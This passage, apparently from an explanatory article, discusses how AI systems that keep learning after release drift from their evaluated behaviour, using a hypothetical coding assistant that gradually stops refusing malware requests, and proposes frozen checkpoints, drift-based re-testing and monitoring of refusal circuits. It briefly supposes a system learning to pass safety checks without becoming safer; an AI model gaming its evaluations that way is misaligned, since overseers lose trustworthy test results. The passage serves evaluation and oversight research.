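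Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, many users, most with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses. The assistant learns that giving way usually satisfies people, so it refuses less and less. The original test result no longer describes the assistant's behavior, even though no attacker has interfered and the developer has not released an update.

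Such a system could change during the compliance experiment even if the experiment took only an afternoon. If the team first sent all the requests that lacked the safety paragraph, the model might learn from them before the second condition began. Alternating the conditions would not fully solve this, because a request with the paragraph could influence the model's answer to a later one without it. The best solution is to give each condition its own copy of the same saved checkpoint and switch learning off. The result would then apply to that checkpoint, and the team would need further tests to find out how long the result remained useful.

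Oxford AIGI suggests that regulators could require developers to log what a system learns and test it again if it moves too far from its evaluated state. If the compliance rate drifted steadily, the team could estimate how long a result would last:

useful life = equivalence margin / drift per day

If the margin is three points and the system drifts by 0.1 points a day, the drift would use up the margin in 30 days. Real drift may be sudden or affect only some kinds of request, so the team would still need regular checks. The team would also have to keep the system from learning from those checks, or the system might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

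Another proposal is to monitor the parts of the network that produce refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's answers change. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking these parts as a model learns. Developers could also try to keep the safety behaviour in a separate component that doesn't learn, but in current models the same weights support safety and other abilities.
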